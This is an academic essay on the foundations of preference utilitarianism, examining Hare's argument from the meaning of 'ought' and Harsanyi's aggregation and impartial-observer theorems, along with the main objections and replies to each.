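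Neither reason explains why we should ignore the ten bullies, the admirers of athletes or the wants that the machine would create. A utilitarian could still defend some of these exclusions indirectly, since a town that refuses to count malice may end up with less of it, and so with more satisfied preferences in the long run. But this defense fails if indulging the bullies would produce more total satisfaction even in the long run. To protect the victim in that case, a preference utilitarian has to hold that satisfying some preferences is worth nothing, and has to justify this by something other than what people want.

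## Hare's argument from the meaning of moral words

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, began his argument for the preference view with the word "ought", whereas its defenders usually begin with an account of what is good for a person. He thought that anyone who used the word consistently and knew the facts would become a preference utilitarian. Pigden (1996) explains in *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* that Hare offered this as an analysis of moral concepts and refused to rely on intuitions because he believed that doing so leads to relativism. Philosophers call his theory universal prescriptivism. He gave the fullest version of the argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

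### Prescribing for everyone

Hare's first premise is that moral judgements are prescriptive. Someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to repay the loan" also accepts the command "Let me repay it", and so wants to repay it more than they want anything incompatible with repaying it. One objection is that people often don't do what they think they ought to do. Hare answered that these people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in a weakened sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he later granted that "ought" is only close in meaning to "must", though it works like "must" in rigorous moral reasoning. It is hard to tell whether he is describing how people use "ought" or proposing a stricter meaning.

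His second premise is that moral judgements are universalizable. If I judge that I ought to do something in one case, I have to make the same judgement about every case that differs only in which individuals are involved. Sidgwick's axiom of impartiality is similar, but Hare thought the requirement was part of what "ought" means. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagined a country where creditors may imprison debtors who don't pay. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. B can decide to have A locked up, but if he judges that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to have him locked up as well. Hare thought the argument worked even if B had no debts, because the principle would still cover the imaginary case in which B was in A's position.

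To imagine being in A's position, B has to imagine having A's character and wants as well as A's debts. Hare's third premise connects those imagined wants with B's real ones. Allan Gibbard named it conditional reflection:

*If I fully know that I would want something in a certain situation, then I now want it, equally strongly, for that situation.*

The premise means that if I know how much you hate waiting, I now want not to be kept waiting in the imaginary case where I am just like you. It doesn't mean that this knowledge makes me want you not to wait. Hare defended the premise by claiming that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that when I think of an imagined person as myself, I already side with that person's wants. He built up to this claim from the case of suffering, where it is most plausible. If I really grasp how much a burn would hurt me, I can hardly be indifferent to being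 burned.

### The teacher and the two students

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, tests the argument on a small example. A teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time, and the secretary phones to say that they are already waiting. The weather is beautiful, so the teacher would rather cycle to the office than drive, with strength +4. The students want her there as soon as possible, so they are against her cycling, John with strength −3 and Mary with −2. Hare more or less took for granted that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, and Rabinowicz grants this for the sake of argument. The total for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so a preference utilitarian will tell her to drive.

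Hare has to get the same answer from his three premises. In the actual situation, the teacher wants to cycle. She imagines being in John's place, and by conditional reflection acquires a want of strength −3 about that case. She does the same for Mary, with a strength of −2. Hare concludes that the conflict between three people has become a conflict among the teacher's own wants, which she can settle as she would any other. For example, if her bicycle were blocking her parking space, she would weigh the bother of moving it against the bother of parking elsewhere.

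G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) saw a gap in this argument. The teacher's three wants concern three different situations, two of them imaginary, whereas both wants in the parking case concern the same situation. If she cycles today, she gets what she wants for today without frustrating her wish not to be kept waiting if she were John. Rabinowicz calls this the no-conflict problem.

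Universalizability doesn't solve the problem, even though it requires the teacher to find one prescription that covers all three situations. Hare's procedure takes one want, extends it to the other situations, and checks whether it is stronger than the wants there. This works if only John is waiting. The teacher's +4 outweighs his −3, and the total, +1, also favours cycling. For this reason Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, argues that Schueler misread Hare, and that the real difficulty is the one Persson found in cases with more than two people. When Mary is waiting too, the teacher's +4 outweighs the −3 in the situation where she is John and the −2 in the situation where she is Mary. She can therefore prescribe cycling for all three situations, although the total is −1. Her want is compared with each student's separately, so the students' wants are never added together.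 If thirty students were waiting, each with a want of −3, the total would be −86 and she could still prescribe cycling.

### Attempts to close the gap

Persson suggested that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three situations is real, and give each a one-in-three chance. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2) ÷ 3 = −⅓, so she should drive. Harsanyi had already used a similar device. But Hare wanted a moral argument that a rational person with all the relevant information would accept, and the teacher knows who she is. Persson admitted that this made the device awkward for Hare. Rabinowicz adds that if she only pretends to accept the premises, she has no reason to actually accept the conclusion.

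Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg instead compared the teacher's task to revising beliefs. When people learn something new, they should normally change their other beliefs as little as possible. The teacher starts with the wants (+4, −3, −2) and needs a uniform set (x, x, x), so perhaps she should choose the x that changes her wants least. Suppose we measure the change as we measure distance in ordinary space. We then look for the x that minimises

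(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²

which is the average of the three numbers, −⅓. The average always has the same sign as the total, so in any choice between doing something and not doing it, this method gives the utilitarian answer.

We could also measure how much her wants change in other ways. If we add up the sizes of the three changes without squaring them, the best x is the middle number. If we look only at the largest of the three changes, the best x is halfway between the smallest and largest numbers. The table gives the results for the teacher, and for someone in her position who wants to cycle ten times as much.

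| What we minimise | x for (+4, −3, −2) | x for (+40, −3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared changes | −⅓ | +11⅔ |
| Sum of the changes | −2 | −2 |
| Largest change | +½ | +18½ |

Under the second method, she should drive however much she wants to cycle, because two of the three wants are against cycling. Under the third, she should cycle even in the original case. All three methods are impartial, so we can't use impartiality to single out the one that utilitarians need. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness, and Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why a measure with that feature should lead to utilitarianism. Elstein suggests that we already average when we weigh our own wants against each other, and could do the same with other people's. But a critic of utilitarianism will ask why we should treat a conflict between people like a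 conflict within one person, and Hare's argument was supposed to answer that.

It is also unclear why the teacher should change her wants as little as possible. We have a reason not to give up beliefs needlessly, because we take them to be true. Wants aren't true or false, at least on Hare's view, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Rabinowicz can suggest only that large changes in our wants may be harder to make than small ones.

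Elstein's own solution stays closer to Hare, and Rabinowicz now finds it "somewhat less question-begging". Hare extended the teacher's actual want to the imaginary situations, whereas Elstein has her extend her wants about the imaginary situations to the actual one. She has a want of −3 about the case in which she is John. That case has the same universal features as the actual case, so she applies the −3 to the actual case too, and does the same with Mary's −2. All three wants now concern today's meeting, and they add up to −1.

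Universalizability applies to moral judgements, but the teacher's wish not to be kept waiting if she were John isn't yet a moral judgement. Rabinowicz says he doesn't know what entitles her to universalize it. Elstein answers that if she takes a want into account in deciding what she ought to do, she is treating it as a moral reason, and a reason in one case is a reason in every case exactly like it. The reason needn't settle what she ought to do, because other reasons can outweigh it.

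This is a good answer if she has to treat every want as a moral reason. But she might think she shouldn't waste other people's time, and that her fondness for cycling in the sun has nothing to do with what she ought to do. She could apply that principle to everyone, including herself in John's place. T. M. Scanlon asked Hare why preferences should be the only material for moral decisions. Elstein replies that, on Hare's view, there are no reasons to begin with, so we have to construct them from our preferences. That reply depends on Hare's theory of what moral judgements are. Scanlon rejects that theory and thinks there are facts about reasons.

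Zeno Vendler thought there was no gap to close. He argued that when the teacher imagines being John, she imagines the same meeting from John's point of view, not a different situation. According to Vendler, "I" is an empty frame that any set of experiences could fill. If he is right, all three wants already concern the actual meeting, and they conflict.

Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it creates a worse problem. Conditional reflection is plausible because people care about themselves, including about what would happen to them in imaginary circumstances. If imagining being John is just imagining John's experience, the teacher isn't imagining anything happening to herself, so her concern for herself gives her no reason to adopt his wants. The wants still conflict, but only because they belong to different people, as they did at the start. Elstein thinks Hare can accept Vendler's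 view of imagination and still apply the premises to points of view instead of situations. He objects that universalizability plays no role in Vendler's version. Vendler simply assumes that morality requires indifference between the points of view, and that assumption is no more neutral than Sidgwick's axioms.

### Wants one would disown

All these repairs except Vendler's keep conditional reflection, and Rabinowicz raises an obvious doubt about it. I may know that if I were a sadist I would want to hurt people, but this doesn't make me want now to hurt people in that case, and in fact I want to be stopped.

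He suggests limiting the principle to wants that one doesn't regard as corrupt or irrational, and treating it as a requirement on people who are well integrated and trust themselves, not as a truth about the word "I". Bas van Fraassen proved that someone who violates a similar principle for beliefs will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, as long as they think there is some chance of being in the imagined situation. Rabinowicz once hoped for a parallel proof about wants. He now points out that the teacher has no chance of being exactly in John's position, so nobody can use such bets to make her lose money for ignoring what she would want there.

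Elstein adds more counterexamples. If I were a willing heroin addict, I would want heroin. If I believed that crisps were healthy, I would want to eat a lot of them. I don't now want my imaginary self to get what he wants in either case. Elstein thinks we normally defer to our imagined wants because we take them to show what would be in our interest, and that we stop deferring when we have reason to believe they don't. For example, if I preferred strawberry ice cream to chocolate but had mixed up the tubs, I would ask for the tub of chocolate, but I now want to get the strawberry in that case.

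With this restriction, the argument leads to a utilitarianism of informed preferences. But it now relies on a distinction between what people want and what is in their interest, and Elstein takes his account of interests from outside the argument. He favours defining a person's interests by the advice that a fully informed and rational version of them would give. A hedonist could instead define interests in terms of pleasure and follow the rest of the argument.

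The same question arises about wants that don't concern one's own life. Elstein supposes that he cared very much about Venice. It seems he could understand what that is like without wanting Venice to survive in the case where he cares about it, especially if he would never learn its fate. He concludes, as Gibbard had, that conditional reflection doesn't apply to such wants. Hare was reluctant to limit the principle this way and wrote in 1981 that a full account would give weight to all preferences.

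Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, noticed that Hare had listed suffering among people's motivations and preferences, although suffering is one way of having a preference frustrated. As Elstein reports the argument, we take on other people's preferences because we realise what it would be like to have them frustrated. What it would be like is a matter of experience, so we should take on only the preferences that affect experience, and Hare's argument then supports hedonistic utilitarianism. Hare seems to have agreed in later work.

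Elstein rejects this. He thinks we can sympathise with someone whose strongest wants go unsatisfied even if she never finds out, which is Ada's position before her friend speaks. Many people feel that sympathy, but a hedonist will say that Ada is no worse off until she learns the truth, and the meanings of "ought" and "I" don't show who is right. To derive preference utilitarianism rather than hedonism from the argument, Elstein has to rely on the kind of judgement about cases that Hare had hoped to avoid.

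### The fanatic

In 1963 Hare conceded that a fanatic could escape his argument. Pigden's example is Captain Bligh, who judges that he ought to have a disobedient sailor, Burkitt, flogged. Bligh then has to accept the command "Let me be flogged if I am in Burkitt's position". Most people in Bligh's place would give up the judgement. But a fanatic who cares more about punishing disobedience than about avoiding a flogging himself can accept the command and keep the judgement, and Hare could not show that such a person was inconsistent.

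That early version also stopped too many people who weren't fanatics. A convicted burglar could challenge the judge to accept "Let me be imprisoned if I am in his position", and no ordinary judge could then sentence anyone. Hare replied that the judge should also imagine being one of the burglar's future victims, and choose whichever course people had the weakest objections to. Pigden cites J. W. Roxbee Cox, who asked whether Hare derived utilitarianism from his analysis of "ought" or assumed it to save the analysis from disaster.

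By 1981 Hare thought that conditional reflection dealt with the fanatic too. If Bligh fully imagines the flogging, he acquires an aversion to being flogged in Burkitt's place that is as strong as Burkitt's own. Bligh's ideal of discipline counts only as one more want, so if its strength is 6 and Burkitt's aversion is 10, Bligh has to give way. Hare accepted that an ideal could be strong enough to outweigh the aversion, but thought this very unlikely. Pigden concludes that fanaticism remains an option unless conditional reflection is a conceptual truth, and that the cases of the sadist and the addict make this hard to believe.

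The restriction that excludes wants about Venice also changes the fanatic's position. Suppose that ten people each want, with strength 3, a gay man to be imprisoned for his sexuality, and that the man wants to stay free with strength 20. If all their wants count, the total favours prison by 10. If people don't have to take on each other's fanatical wants, each fanatic compares only his own 3 with the man's 20, and has to oppose imprisonment. But a single fanatic whose want had strength 25 would favour prison by 5, while everyone else would ignore his want and oppose prison by 20. Hare acknowledged in 1988 that in such a case "we cannot argue with him".

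Elstein thinks we can. This fanatic knows that other people are right to ignore his want when they decide what ought to happen. If he imagines himself in their place, he must accept that he would be right to ignore it too. So he can't prescribe for everyone that the want should count, and universalizability requires him to stop counting it himself. This argument may work against a fanatic who agrees that his want has no bearing on anyone's interests. A more determined fanatic will say that living in a virtuous society is in his interest, and Elstein will again need an independent account of what people's interests are.

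### Singer's change of mind

Hare always allowed that people could avoid his conclusion by no longer making moral judgements. Elstein describes a subtler way out, in which someone uses a word that guides action much as "ought" does but doesn't require universal prescriptions, and asks why they should go back to "ought". Hare was inclined to answer that moral thinking is in our own interest. Elstein would rather show that universalizability is unavoidable for anyone who acts on reasons at all, which is an argument about agency rather than language. He also thinks this makes the conclusion more believable, because if utilitarianism followed from the meaning of "ought", people who doubted it would be misusing the word, and they don't seem to be.

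Others have defended parts of the argument but claimed less for it. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, keeps a restricted version that constrains what we can consistently judge but doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself. Peter Singer, Hare's best-known follower, made a similar concession in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism* (1990). He agreed with J. L. Mackie that analysing the meanings of words can't compel anyone to be a utilitarian, but thought Hare could still reach his conclusion by borrowing some of Mackie's arguments. Southan (2017), in *Peter Singer, R.M. Hare, and the Trouble With Logical Consistency*, observes that philosophers now largely reject Hare's theory of moral language, and that it survives mainly through Singer's popularity.

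In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025), Singer recalls that he had derived preference utilitarianism from universal prescriptivism, "following Hare". He has since given up both. His doubts began around the deadline for the third edition of his *Practical Ethics* (2011), which tries to combine preference utilitarianism with the idea that happiness is good from an impersonal point of view. He now calls that combination awkward. While he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek were writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), their book on Sidgwick, she persuaded him that hedonistic utilitarianism was more defensible. He links the change to their acceptance that ethics is objective.

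The two changes could go together. Hare based moral judgements on what people want because he thought there were no moral facts to base them on. Someone who comes to believe in moral facts can ask whether getting what we want is really good. They may decide that it isn't, but they could also decide that it is, or that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. Moore, for example, thought that ethics was objective and was a fierce critic of hedonism.

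## Harsanyi's theorems and what they add up

None of the arguments so far has given a strong reason to add one person's welfare to another's. Mill addressed this in a footnote, and Hare's teacher could prescribe cycling for everyone no matter how many students were waiting. In papers of 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi tried to supply a reason, starting from how a sensible person chooses between gambles. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) say his argument may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. They suspect that ethicists have neglected it because of the mathematics, but the central steps need only simple arithmetic.

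### Measuring with gambles

We know that Ada would rather hear the truth from her friend than get a letter, and would rather get a letter than never know, but we don't know how much better the letter is than never knowing. To find out, we assign 1 to hearing from the friend and 0 to never knowing, and ask Ada to imagine a gamble between those two outcomes. We then ask what chance of hearing from the friend would make the gamble exactly as good as getting the letter for sure. If she answers 80 per cent, the letter gets 0.8, but if she answers 10 per cent, it gets 0.1, only a little above never knowing.

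These numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They are useful because the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their chances. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ada hears from the friend or gets the letter. She finds the letter as good as an 80 per cent chance of hearing from the friend, so we can replace the letter with that chance. She then has a 50 per cent chance of hearing from the friend directly through the toss and a 40 per cent chance through the gamble that replaced the letter, or 90 per cent in total. The toss therefore has a utility of 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8.

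For this to work, Ada's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
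- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

Independence allowed us to replace the letter with a gamble. For Ada, the step from never knowing to the letter is four times as large as the step from the letter to the friend, whichever numbers we choose for the ends of the scale. So gambles turn Ada's ordinal scale into a cardinal one, but they don't let us compare her scale with anyone else's.

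### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns a moral ranking, which orders outcomes and gambles by how good they are overall, and a separate ranking for each person. It has three conditions:

1. The moral ranking meets the four conditions on gambles.
2. So does each person's ranking.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

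The third condition is ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means that we judge the gambles before we know how they turn out. The theorem shows that the moral ranking must then order outcomes by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

Harsanyi took each person's ranking of gambles to consist of that person's preferences. The proof is the same if the ranking instead orders gambles by how good they are for the person, as Greaves takes it to do in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves's interpretation leaves open what makes a gamble good for someone.

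Suppose a theatre can give Cara and Dan either one seat or two standing places. For each of them, a seat has utility 1 and missing the play has utility 0. Each finds standing as good as a coin toss for the seat, so standing has utility 0.5. If both stand, their utilities are (0.5, 0.5). If they toss a coin for the seat, the result is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and each has an expected utility of 0.5. The two options are equally good for Cara and equally good for Dan, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

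By the first condition, the moral ranking has von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers too. Write G(c, d) for the number it gives to an outcome where Cara's utility is c and Dan's is d. The moral value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results, so

G(0.5, 0.5) = ½G(1, 0) + ½G(0, 1).

If it is equally good for Cara or Dan to get the seat, all three outcomes have the same value, so the equal outcome gets no extra value for being equal. Ranking outcomes by the position of the worse-off person would violate one of the conditions, because that rule gives the standing places 0.5 and both results of the toss 0, although neither Cara nor Dan prefers standing to the toss.

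The same method gives the general result. Compare a coin toss between (c, d) and (0, 0) with a coin toss between (c, 0) and (0, d). Cara's expected utility is half of c in both, and Dan's is half of d, so the two tosses are equally good overall. If we set G(0, 0) at zero, it follows that

G(c, d) = G(c, 0) + G(0, d).

Now compare getting (c, 0) for sure with a gamble that has a chance c of giving (1, 0) and otherwise gives (0, 0). Those are equally good for both people as well, so G(c, 0) is c times G(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Dan, and therefore

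G(c, d) = c × G(1, 0) + d × G(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum in which each person's weight is the moral value of giving that person the seat and the other person nothing.

The proof assumes that every combination of utilities it mentions is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades without stating it. They think the assumption is harmless, since a moral theory should also cover imaginary cases, and the theorem has other proofs that don't need it.

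*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a moral ranking that violates the Pareto condition only a little is still close to a weighted sum. Completeness may be harder to satisfy, because Ada might have no settled view about how a loyal friend compares with a successful career. We would then need several utility functions to describe her preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends earlier work on combining such incomplete preferences, in which different conditions about agreement lead to different rules for combining them.

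### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other theorem, from 1953, resembles the device that Persson suggested to Hare. It concerns an observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thought that moral preferences are the ones a rational observer would have in this position. He added a "principle of acceptance", that an observer who was certain to become Cara would rank gambles as Cara does. Given this principle, an observer who also meets the four conditions ranks outcomes by putting everyone's utilities on a single scale and averaging them.

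In the earlier example, one policy gives A and B ten units each, and the other gives A twenty-five and B nothing. If the units are the observer's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the equal policy is worth 10 and the unequal one 12.5, so the observer chooses the unequal policy. Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. His parties don't know the chances of ending up in each position, and they choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, which here is the equal policy. According to *What is the general Welfare* (2025), critics of both Harsanyi and Rawls have asked how anyone could know that all rational people would agree on either principle.

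*To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) used questionnaires to compare how people rank risky payments with how they rank distributions of income among several people. It found systematic differences that didn't depend on cultural background, which suggests that people don't ordinarily treat the two kinds of choice alike. Harsanyi could reply that his theory concerns how people should judge when they are fully rational and impartial. But someone who is more cautious about other people's incomes than about their own risks may have a moral reason for it, and would then deny that morality is what a self-interested observer would choose.

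The observer also needs a single scale to compare how good it is to be Cara with a seat and how good it is to be Dan with a seat. The principle of acceptance does not provide one, because it covers only gambles among Cara's outcomes or among Dan's. In *Extending the Original Position*, Hammond connects this problem with an objection by Prasanta Pattanaik and proposes letting the observer also choose the probabilities of becoming each person. Those choices would fix the comparison, but they depend on extended preferences, or preferences about being one person rather than another, and it is debatable whether all rational people must share them.

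### Whether a fair lottery is better than a gift

The aggregation theorem avoids these imaginary choices, so more depends on its three conditions. The best-known objection to the first came from Peter Diamond in 1967. Suppose the theatre has one seat and no standing room. It can give the seat to Cara or toss a coin between her and Dan. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, independence lets us replace (0, 1) with (1, 0) in the toss. Cara then gets the seat whichever way the coin lands, so the toss must be exactly as good as giving her the seat. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Dan a fair chance.

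Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, show that we can respect this judgement without giving up the Pareto condition. They replace independence in the moral ranking with a weaker symmetry condition. It implies that giving Cara a one-third chance of the seat and Dan the remaining chance is as good as giving Cara two thirds and Dan one third. They also require that tossing a coin between two equally good options is better than either option whenever people disagree about which they prefer. The moral ranking must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as c + d + cd, where c and d are Cara's and Dan's expected utilities. Giving Cara the seat scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

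If the standing places become available again, they score 1.25, the same as the toss. The rule rewards equal chances, so it doesn't satisfy someone who cares about equal results.

Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi's main reply, made in 1975, was that if artificial lotteries had moral value, we would have to accept some very counterintuitive policies. He also argued that a society should be at least as rational as its members, and so should follow independence if they do. This argument is not very convincing by itself. Independence is plausible for one person's choices because a prize she doesn't win is no use to her. But Diamond argues that a chance Dan had and lost may still matter to how fairly he has been treated.

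A better argument for Harsanyi starts from what happens after the toss. If Cara wins the toss, the theatre is again about to give her the seat, and on Diamond's view tossing a coin would be better. So it seems the theatre should toss again, and never hand over the seat. Diamond's supporters can answer that Dan has now had his chance, and that tossing again would be unfair to Cara. This is a sensible answer, but it means that "Cara gets the seat after a fair toss" and "Cara gets the seat as a favour" are morally different outcomes. If we list them separately, we can no longer use independence to exchange one for the other, and preferring the toss doesn't violate it.

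A utilitarian can accept that description if unfairness is bad for someone. Suppose Dan would resent being passed over, so that his utility is −0.2 when Cara gets the seat as a favour and 0 when he loses a fair toss. Total utility is then 0.8 if Cara is given the seat and 1 if they toss for it. But if Dan is no worse off for the unfairness, and we still think the toss is better, our moral ranking depends on something besides how things go for each person. Diamond's example is then an objection to the Pareto condition, or to welfarism.

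One can also keep the sum and drop the second condition. If a 50 per cent chance of the seat is worth 0.6 to each of them instead of 0.5, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the seat to one of them outright is worth 1. But valuing chances this way violates expected utility theory.

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026), a computer science paper, shows that total utility and fairness also behave differently when items of uncertain value are divided. A division that maximises total expected utility before the values are known also maximises the expected total afterwards. This consistency does not extend to envy-freeness, which holds when nobody would rather have someone else's share. In one example, a division that was envy-free beforehand had less than a 1 per cent chance of being envy-free afterwards, while another that was not envy-free beforehand had a 99 per cent chance of becoming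 so. A utilitarian therefore never has to choose between judging a division before the values are known and judging it after, but someone who cares about fairness often does.

### Gambles that everyone prefers

Ex ante Pareto applies to gambles, and a gamble can be good for everyone in prospect even though every possible result is bad for someone. The principle looks nearly impossible to deny if we overlook this, because it then seems to require only that we give people what is better for all of them. Harsanyi saw it as a way of excluding "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

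Suppose one coin toss will give seats to both Cara and Dan or to neither, and another will give a seat to exactly one of them. Each person has an even chance of a seat in both cases, so the condition implies that the two tosses are equally good. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss, because it guarantees them the same outcome. The theorem's proof relied on this kind of comparison, so anyone who denies that the tosses are equally good has a principled way to avoid the conclusion.

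Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have a more elaborate objection. Suppose standing is slightly less pleasant, with a utility of 0.45, so that Cara and Dan both prefer to toss for the seat. A planner who cares about inequality knows that the toss will lead to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and that if she could foresee which, she would choose (0.45, 0.45) instead. It seems odd for her to choose the toss only because she can't foresee the result. Harsanyi's supporters can reply that by forbidding the toss she would deny both people something that is in their interest at the time. The reply has some force, but the loser is also an individual, not a superindividual state, and will end up worse off than if both had stood.

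Other doubts concern people's beliefs. Suppose two rivals are considering a duel. Each would gain 10 by winning and lose 50 by losing, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so both prefer to fight, and ex ante Pareto implies that the duel is good. But one of them must lose, so the total will be −40. No single estimate of their chances would make the duel worthwhile for both. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont concluded that people have authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact.

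Mongin and Pivato (2018) put this limit in general terms. A moral ranking can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty is resolved if everyone accepts the same probabilities. It can't always do so if people's probabilities differ, and Harsanyi's theorems don't extend to that case. Using the best available probabilities for everybody can restore the theorems, which is natural if people's rankings concern what is good for them. If the rankings express their preferences, it means replacing what people want with what they would want if they were better informed, which Harsanyi was willing to do.

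Harsanyi also used an argument without gambles, which Marcus Fleming had developed in 1952. Suppose that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation is irrelevant to which is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, we can then use a small benefit to one person as a unit, divide everyone else's benefits into steps of equal value to it, and rank outcomes by the total number of steps. This avoids the problems raised by Diamond's lottery and the duel. But the steps are defined as equal in moral value, and they may not be equal in welfare.

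### Adding utility and adding welfare

Amartya Sen used that gap between utility and welfare in the 1970s to raise the most influential objection to the aggregation theorem, and John Weymark later developed the objection. Both accept the proof, but they object that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which nobody has shown to measure welfare.

Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, two people have welfare of 100 and 0, and in another, they both have 36.

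| Outcome | Sum of welfare | Sum of utility |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| (36, 36) | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Bentham would choose the first outcome because it contains more total welfare, while Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights, ranks the second higher because it contains more total utility. Someone who accepts the theorem could describe this result as giving priority to the worse off, because the same gain in welfare produces more utility when it goes to a person who has little.

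The square root describes an attitude to risk. A person with this utility function prefers a guaranteed 36 to a coin toss between 100 and 0, since the guaranteed outcome has a utility of 6 and the toss has an expected utility of only 5. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem's main lesson is that attitudes to risk and to inequality go together. If it is reasonable to be cautious with your own welfare, the moral ranking gives some extra weight to equality. But if a unit of welfare should count the same in a gamble however much the person already has, the moral ranking goes by total welfare.

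The missing premise is therefore that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is greater. Broome named this Bernoulli's hypothesis and pointed out that it is implausible at first sight. It implies that a coin toss that would either double your welfare or reduce it to zero is as good as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. The theorem, together with impartiality between people, implies that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone. If there is one correct attitude, they think risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. Perhaps it does, but a person who is cautious about risk will find it easier to doubt that there is one correct attitude.

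A classical utilitarian who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis must sometimes violate the Pareto condition. Suppose two people can have either a welfare of 36 each for certain, or a coin toss that gives one of them 100 and the other 0. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the certain outcome is better for both, with an expected utility of 6 rather than 5. But total welfare is 100 however the toss lands, and only 72 under the certain outcome. To maximise total welfare, the utilitarian must choose the toss, even though it is the worse prospect for both people.

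In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) use a similar conflict to answer Sen. They assume that an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, as Bentham did, can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that each person's welfare must then be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and that any other observer who meets the conditions must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Classical utilitarianism is therefore compatible with Harsanyi's conditions only if Sen's gap is closed. The proof doesn't establish that they are compatible, and a critic can take the conflict over the coin toss as evidence that they aren't.

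Weymark's version of the objection is about measurement. We start with purely ordinal facts about which gambles are better than which. Utilities that we average are one convenient way to represent those facts, but we could square all the numbers and change the formula to match, and the same ranking would no longer look like a sum. Weymark (2005), *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers attempts by Broome and Mathias Risse to show that the usual representation is more than a convenience. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but finds that it gives no compelling moral reason to treat the numbers as cardinal.

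### Whether welfare had a scale to begin with

Harsanyi seems never to have understood what Sen was asking. He accused Sen of accepting utilitarian choices and using an odd vocabulary to disguise this. Greaves argues that Harsanyi was right not to understand the question, because before the 1940s nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in welfare to be twice as large as another.

Greaves calls Sen and Weymark's critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". She compares the word "welfare" to the word "big" as applied to cubes. We all know which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide between these. If someone proposes to mean twice the side length, it would be silly to object that they haven't proved that this is what "twice as big" really means. In the same way, Greaves thinks, Harsanyi proposed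 a precise meaning for a vague word and then showed that utilitarianism, understood in that sense, follows from his conditions.

Greaves's reply is strongest if there is no other good scale, and she considers a few. A hedonist might count the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or might find that happiness depends on something in the brain with its own units, such as a rate of firing. Greaves objects that nothing guarantees that such units track how much a change matters, whereas a scale based on which gambles are better for someone is bound to have some connection with how much it matters. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest other scales. We could say that a state is half as good as another if two years in it are as good as one year in the other, though this assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Or we could ask people to rank exchanges, and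 treat two steps as equal when exchanging the lower outcome for the higher is equally good in both cases. This last method assumes very little about what welfare is.

So at least one of the other scales looks about as natural as the one based on gambles. Treating the dispute as verbal also raises a practical difficulty. Suppose Ada would rather have a headache for one hour than toss a coin between two hours and none. Measured by her gambles, the second hour is worse than the first. Bentham would multiply intensity by duration, so if the pain is equally intense throughout, he would count the two hours equally. We can call either number "welfare", but our choice of measure will sometimes determine whether we spare one person a second hour or another person a first. We need a reason for that choice, which a definition doesn't provide.

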